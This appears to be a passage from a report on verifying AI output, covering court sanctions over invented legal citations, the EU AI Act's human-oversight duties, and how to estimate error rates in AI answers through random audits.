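A policy that requires lawyers to check doesn't ensure that they do. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case over invented citations, although their firm had a policy restricting the use of AI. The judge did not sanction the firm. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. A database lookup can show in seconds whether a case exists, so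 invented cases are unusually easy to catch, but a lawyer still has to spend time checking whether a real case supports the argument.

Failing to check a model's output also harms people other than the user. A New York judge quoted by AFP warned that invented citations waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. In Canada, National Magazine counted 138 decisions between January 2024 and April 2026 in which courts flagged fictitious citations, and courts found or presumed that AI was the source in 102 of them. The magazine complains that every institutional response has targeted the people who use the tools rather than the companies that make them.

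The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, between developers and the organisations that use them. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An assistant that only answers questions about bank fees would not normally count as high-risk.

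### Measuring what still gets through

A company can estimate the error rate among answers that pass its checks by having people review a random sample of them. Complaints are a poor substitute because customers won't complain about errors they don't notice.

Passed answers can still contain errors even if an audit sample has none. If 1% of passed answers were wrong, the chance of finding no error in 300 of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if an audit of 300 answers finds no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. When a sample has no errors, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the bank would need 1,500 answers without an error, which would cost $6,000 to audit at $4 each. A single error among 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

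This calculation assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch 80%, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.2%. If they catch a third, as the physicians did with the draft replies, the bound is 3%. Auditors therefore need more time and better evidence than ordinary reviewers, and the company should test them with planted errors too.

The sample should also separately cover the kinds of question where errors do the most harm. For example, one of the models tested on loan agreements was far less accurate when a borrower had narrowly broken a limit. Three hundred answers drawn from all traffic might include only a few such breaches.

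Auditing has to continue while the system is in use. Kiyani and colleagues' method still sends the expensive check a small random sample of the answers it would otherwise have accepted or rejected outright. Without that sample, the system couldn't learn about the errors it was accepting or correct a threshold that had become too lenient. The company should also repeat the full audit whenever it changes the model.
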